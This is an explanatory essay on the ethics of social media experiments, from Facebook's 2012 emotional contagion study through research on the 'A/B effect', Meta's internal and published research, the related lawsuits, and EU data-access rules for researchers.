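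Unlike Facebook's study, this one went to a university ethics committee first. By the university's account, the committee reviewed it as one of four planned studies and thought it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a warning but told the moderators that the risks had been minimal. After the moderators went public in April 2025, many users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. An IRB with the power to refuse might have stopped the study, but a finding of minimal risk did not reassure the people in it.

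### Do people object to experiments in particular?

Watts's argument implies that people are inconsistent, since they tolerate manipulation until someone studies it. Meyer (2015) called a version of this inconsistency the "A/B illusion", and argued that it can be more ethical to run an A/B test without consent than to impose an untested policy on everyone. Watts later co-authored *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether people think this way in 16 experiments with 5,873 people.

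In the first experiment, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that the director prints the precautions on all doctors' badges, others that he hangs posters in all the treatment rooms, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

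Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call the A/B effect, in eight of the nine domains they tried, including genetic testing, retirement plans and self-driving cars. The effect was usually weaker than in the hospital scenario, and it did not appear for basic income policies. Clinicians showed it as strongly as laypeople did. When the researchers coded the reasons people gave in four of the experiments, 18% of those who had read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy made this complaint, although the policies gave people no more say.

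Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, thought much of this was a statistical mistake. They imagined two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to an experiment that assigns desserts at random, even though nobody dislikes experiments themselves. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least.

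Participants in the 2019 study had rated only one option each, so the critics estimated ratings of the less acceptable policy by pairing answers from different people. Across seven of the nine domains, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less acceptable policies 3.44, so the critics found no aversion to experiments there. They rejected the two remaining scenarios on other grounds. In the hospital story, for example, only the director who experiments knows about both badges and posters, yet he gives each patient the benefit of just one.

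The same three researchers had run six studies on corporate experiments in *Critical Condition* (2019). When people accepted all the policies in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also found the experiment unacceptable, but less so than the policy itself.

*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), which Watts also co-authored, reports five more experiments in response to the critics. This time, each of the 1,955 participants rated both policies and the A/B test, so the researchers could apply the critics' standard.

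| Scenario | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | Objected to the experiment but to neither policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

The experiment did worse than the less-liked policy in four of the five scenarios, so the dessert problem can't explain the whole effect. The critics had warned that this design would not fix the flaws they saw in the wording of some scenarios, including the first two in the table. The results for genetic testing and retirement plans are harder for them to explain away. Still, only about a quarter of people object to an experiment while accepting both policies. Opinion was also divided, with 44% ranking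 the experiment as the worst of the three options and 37% ranking it as the best.

It is less clear that any of this applies to Facebook. Meyer and colleagues list the emotional contagion study among the controversies that fit their pattern, but none of their nine domains involved social media, and the A/B effect concerns policies that people find unobjectionable. Dietvorst and colleagues counted Facebook's experiment among those that caused anger because they included a policy people disliked in itself, and hiding friends' cheerful posts could well be such a policy. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's respondents were more favorable to a version of the study that only added positive posts, which suggests that they cared about what Facebook did to the feed, not just that it was experimenting.

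Even a clear A/B effect would support only half of Watts's argument. It would show that people judge experiments more harshly than untested policies, which is inconsistent if the two carry the same risks. But people could resolve that inconsistency either by tolerating the experiments, as Watts would like, or by objecting to the policies too.

### What people were angry about

Many members of the public did object to both the experiment and the filtering of the News Feed. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analyzed 2,790 reader comments on 20 British and American news articles about the study. Some commenters were shocked that Facebook experimented on anyone, and compared its users to lab rats or the study to Nazi medicine. Few of them considered that the research might have benefits, so the hostility to social science that Watts described was real. Others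 were upset to learn that the News Feed was filtered at all.

Another group said that they had expected nothing better of Facebook and that its users should be less naive. The rest saw no problem, often for Watts's reason that media and advertisers have always tried to influence people. Hallinan and colleagues did not count how many comments fell into each group, and people who comment on news articles are not a representative sample of the public. But the comments are enough to refute the claim that "we all just accept that as a part of life". The researchers also concluded that different things had bothered different people, so no single remedy would have satisfied them all.

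danah boyd, a colleague of Watts's at Microsoft Research, suspected that the anger had little to do with the study. In the Social Media Collective's *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?*, boyd argued that people resented Facebook's power to decide what they see and that the paper gave them something concrete to be angry about. The comments about filtering fit this explanation, though those about lab rats suggest that experimentation bothered some people in its own right.

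boyd agreed with Watts on a good deal, including that companies should publish more of their research and that it was odd to shun researchers for admitting what news sites and advertisers do silently. But boyd doubted that better knowledge would settle what Facebook ought to do. Suppose the company learned that gloomy posts make people unhappy and began to show fewer of them. Alice might feel better because she no longer sees that Bob is in trouble, while Bob loses the support he was asking for. An experiment can measure the effect on Alice's mood, but somebody still has to decide whether it is worth the cost to Bob, and Facebook was making such decisions every day without oversight. boyd wanted companies to set up ethics boards that include users and outside scholars, with access to every algorithm that could affect users, whether or not anyone called the work research. Watts's proposal,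 that companies study their decisions and publish the results, would leave those decisions with the companies.

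## Did the outcry make platforms ignorant or secretive, as Watts feared?

Watts warned that an outcry over a published study could lead companies to stop studying their effects on people, or to continue in secret. Michelle Meyer and several other ethicists gave nearly the same warning in a comment in *Nature* that month. Symons's *Bioethicists defend 'manipulative' Facebook study* quotes them as fearing that the extreme response could lead to such research "being done in secret or not at all".

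Watts feared that the outcry would cause companies to study or publish less than they otherwise would have. Evidence that platforms had stopped publishing experiments on sensitive subjects would support this, especially if their staff named the 2014 reaction as the reason. It would count against his prediction if platforms kept publishing large experiments on their users, particularly ones with embarrassing results.

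Outsiders cannot distinguish a study that a platform kept secret from one it never ran. The Oxford Internet Institute asked in a post, *Facebook and the brave new world of social research using big data*, "Facebook may stop this kind of research, but how would we know?" Much of the evidence of secrecy comes from leakers and litigants, who pick the most damaging documents.

### Facebook's new research rules

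Facebook first responded by adding review. In October 2014, its chief technology officer announced new rules in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014). Studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or of deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would need enhanced review before they began. A panel of senior researchers and staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy would conduct the reviews. The rules covered internal work as well as research meant for publication.

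*Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how the system worked two years later. Every proposal went to a research lead trained in ethics, who could quickly approve something like a test of a button's color. Sensitive proposals went to a group of five experts, and the research could start only if all five agreed that its benefits were clear and that the researchers had dealt with the possible harms.

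The 2012 experiment would have gone to that group, so the outcry produced the kind of advance review Watts later said had been missing. But Facebook chose the reviewers, and neither Schroepfer nor Jackman said when the company would ask users for consent or tell them about a study afterwards. Facebook also kept the right to run any experiment it considered appropriate under its data use policy, according to Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014).

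Two details of the 2014 rules fit Watts's fear. Working with an academic triggered further review, so a routine study faced less review if Facebook kept it in-house. And Schroepfer said that Facebook should have considered "non-experimental ways" to study emotions. Meyer (2014), in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, called this the most alarming part of the announcement. Academics often settle for weaker methods because they lack access to a platform's data and algorithms, and she did not want a company with that access to give up experiments, the best way to establish causes. She was delighted, though, that Facebook would keep publishing.

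The research did continue, at first with studies that did not alter users' feeds. In 2015 three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, published an analysis in *Science* of how 10.1 million American users came across political news they were likely to disagree with. A year later Burke and Kraut combined surveys of 1,910 users with Facebook's logs to study well-being.

LinkedIn was bolder. Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, reported experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn users over five years. The company had randomly varied its suggestions of people to connect with, which let the researchers test whether acquaintances help people find jobs more than close contacts do. LinkedIn had not told the users that they were part of a study, and some critics objected when the paper appeared. A platform was therefore still willing, eight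 years after the Facebook controversy, to publish a huge experiment without specific consent. (Job contacts are a less touchy subject than emotions.)

### What Meta kept to itself

The evidence of secrecy mostly concerns Facebook (now Meta). In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, had copied. A 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems studied, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

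These surveys measured what teenagers believed about Instagram, so they could not show that it had caused anything. But Facebook had studied a possible harm to teenagers, and it released the slides, with its own annotations, only after the leak.

Project Mercury is closer to what Watts described, because it was an attempt to measure cause and effect. In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings, by lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other platforms, allege that Meta then called off further work and published nothing. One employee reportedly compared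 this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about what they knew of the harm from cigarettes.

Meta denied suppressing the findings and said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Internally, according to the filings, it had blamed the "existing media narrative" about the company. That excuse has a real basis, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. The 2012 experiment avoided this problem because users didn't know anything had changed. Still, Meta could have published the result with that caveat or designed a better study.

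The filings quote documents that the plaintiffs selected and that were not public when the allegations appeared. The filings are good evidence that Meta had an unfavorable result and kept it private, but weaker evidence of why it did so.

Some evidence also supports the other half of Watts's prediction, that the outcry would make platforms ignorant. Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health, according to unredacted documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The documents also record a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to worse mental health.

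### What Meta published

During Project Mercury or soon after it, the same company helped outside academics run some of the largest experiments ever done on a social network with users' consent. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side of the project, which studied Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 US election. The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

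One of them resembles the 2012 experiment. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 adult users in the United States. From late September to late December 2020, Facebook showed a randomly chosen group of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what that group saw. The researchers compared the group's survey answers with those of the other users on eight measures, including hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them.

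The participants had answered an invitation on the platform and given informed consent, and an IRB had approved the project. The researchers didn't tell participants which group they were in. This is strong evidence that a platform can ask permission and still alter a real feed without revealing the purpose of the change.

Requiring consent does make it harder to recruit enough people to detect small effects. The experiment could rule out changes in attitudes of about 0.12 standard deviations or more, while the largest effect in 2012 was 0.02. By the usual formula, a simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. That is feasible with volunteers but much easier for a company that doesn't ask, though such a small effect may not be worth detecting.

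The project also produced a result much like Project Mercury's. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), including Meta employees, paid people to leave one of the platforms for the six weeks before the election and compared them with people who left for only the first of those weeks. Those who stayed off Facebook scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who stayed off Instagram scored 0.04 better. So Meta allegedly buried one finding that quitting Facebook made people feel slightly better and helped to publish another. The most obvious difference is that Meta had agreed in advance to let outsiders report the results of the second study.

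That agreement had limits. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who followed the project as an independent observer, wrote in *Independence by Permission* (2023) that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think it should be a model for future collaborations. Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics relied on them to learn what data existed and what questions they could ask. Meta could not veto findings, but the project had needed its approval to go ahead.

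Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later reported in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, while one of the other experiments was comparing its usual algorithm with a chronological feed. That experiment may therefore have tested a version of the algorithm that spread less untrustworthy news than usual. Outsiders who cannot see a platform's other decisions can easily misinterpret their results, even when everyone involved is honest.

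### Other reasons for secrecy

Project Mercury began six years after the outcry, and much else had happened to Facebook by then. Companies also kept most of their experiments private before 2014, because the results help competitors and bad ones frighten advertisers and investors. The emotional contagion experiment was unusual because Facebook published it.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 gave Facebook a better reason than the outcry to be wary of academics. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had used a quiz app to collect data on up to 87 million people, most of them friends of people who took the quiz, and had passed data to a political consulting firm. Facebook restricted outsiders' access to its data, and in 2019 it agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over privacy violations. In 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying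 political advertising with the help of volunteers, and cited its privacy commitments to the FTC. The FTC replied that its order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research, so in this case privacy was an excuse.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal was still costing Meta money in 2026. In September, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had deceived users about privacy and content moderation, after a trial largely about Cambridge Analytica (MediaPost, *Jury Finds Meta Deceived Users About Privacy, Content Moderation*, 2026). *Pitt profs' testimony helps win civil case* (Levine, 2026) described an October verdict over the protection of users' data that brought a $25 billion fine.

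Lawsuits over harm to young people affect research more directly, because a company's own studies can become evidence against it. Tennessee's attorney general told the jury in the state's trial against Meta that employees had learned of harms through the company's research but that a public "warning never came", as quoted in Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. In a separate New Mexico case, Gil (2026) reports in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, a judge ordered Meta in August 2026 to pay $567 million toward remedying harms from Facebook and Instagram, on top of $375 million in penalties imposed by a jury.

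These lawsuits make secrecy more dangerous for companies but leave ignorance fairly attractive. A company that never looks for harm creates no embarrassing documents, while hiding a harm is part of what the lawsuits allege. A group of states that went to trial in August also alleged that Meta had lied to the public about risks, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

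The Tennessee trial also produced the most direct support for Watts's reasoning. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reported that a senior Meta data analyst testified against releasing the company's user research, because a famous leak had shown him that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it. Watts predicted exactly this reaction to public anger, but the analyst blamed a leak, apparently the one in 2021, and not the response to a paper Facebook had chosen to publish. He was also testifying for a company accused of concealment, which had good reason to present its silence as prudence. No comparable statement ties Project Mercury or the 2021 documents to the events of 2014.

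### How Watts studied platforms afterwards

Watts stayed at Microsoft until 2019 and then moved to the University of Pennsylvania. His later proposals depend much less on companies volunteering their findings. In 2017 he co-wrote an article in *Science* on making joint research by companies and universities reproducible. In 2020 he, Lazer, Pentland and 12 others published *Computational social science: Obstacles and opportunities*, also in *Science*. The paper argued that companies control much of the data the field needs and share it through improvised arrangements that they can end at any time. It called for enforceable guidelines for working with companies, covering ethics, transparency, researchers' autonomy and replication, and for secure data systems that universities could run themselves.

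Watts's studies of YouTube show that researchers can learn about a platform without the company's help. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing records of about 310,000 Americans in a Nielsen panel, which resembled the "opt-in panels" Watts had suggested in 2014. It found little sign that YouTube's recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos. Viewers of these videos often arrived from elsewhere on the web, and their viewing fitted their broader tastes.

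Browsing records can't show what the same person would have watched without the recommendations, so for a 2024 paper the team tried something closer to an experiment. They built bots that first watched the same videos as a real user. One bot then kept copying the user's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users did, especially when those users had watched a lot of partisan videos. Researchers can use this method without YouTube's permission or unwitting participants. But bots have no moods or opinions, so researchers could not have used them to answer the question Facebook asked in 2012.

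Researchers can avoid that by building a separate site. The *Publications* page of Watts's research group at the University of Pennsylvania includes a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which Watts did not co-author. They built their own platform, showed real YouTube videos to nearly 9,000 people, and slanted the recommendations for some participants. The slant had limited effects on participants' policy views. Liu and colleagues noted that academic experiments can only detect effects above a certain size. The ability to detect smaller effects is one advantage the platforms still have.

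Watts has also become more explicit about holding companies to account. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote for *Nature*, disputed the common belief that algorithms are mainly responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. It argued that most people see little of this content, while a small, motivated fringe sees a lot. It called for platforms to be held accountable for what reaches that fringe and to be more transparent, including by collaborating with outside researchers. The claim about algorithms is convenient for the platforms, and Nyhan had been a lead author of the 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources. The bot study, at least, did not depend on a platform's cooperation.

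Watts did not discuss access to platform data in his 2026 interview with Brandt. He said he had returned to academia because Microsoft had become very focused on AI, and because he "could do things in a university" that a corporate lab did not allow. He now works on the problem that social scientists' findings don't fit together. His proposed remedy, which he and Brandt discussed, is to list the many factors that might affect an outcome, run experiments on different combinations of them, and use the results to predict outcomes for untried combinations. He and his colleagues first demonstrated this with cooperation games, not with data from a social network.

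### Europe's alternative to voluntary publication

In 2014 Watts wanted companies to study their own decisions and publish the results. The European Union has since given researchers a legal way to get some of that information. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks, among other things, that the applicant is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it can require the platform to hand over non-public data.

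The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. They list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers may request, so a company can no longer assume that an unfavorable experiment will stay private. The research has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, but under the law these include serious harm to mental well-being, so a study like Project Mercury would seem to qualify. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to provide the data.

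A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public, and the European Commission has begun enforcing it. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get such data. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same kind of failure.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses secrecy better than ignorance. A researcher could use it to request the results of an experiment that Meta had already run on its feed, but not to make Meta run one. The act separately requires the largest platforms to assess their systemic risks every year, but it leaves them much choice about how.
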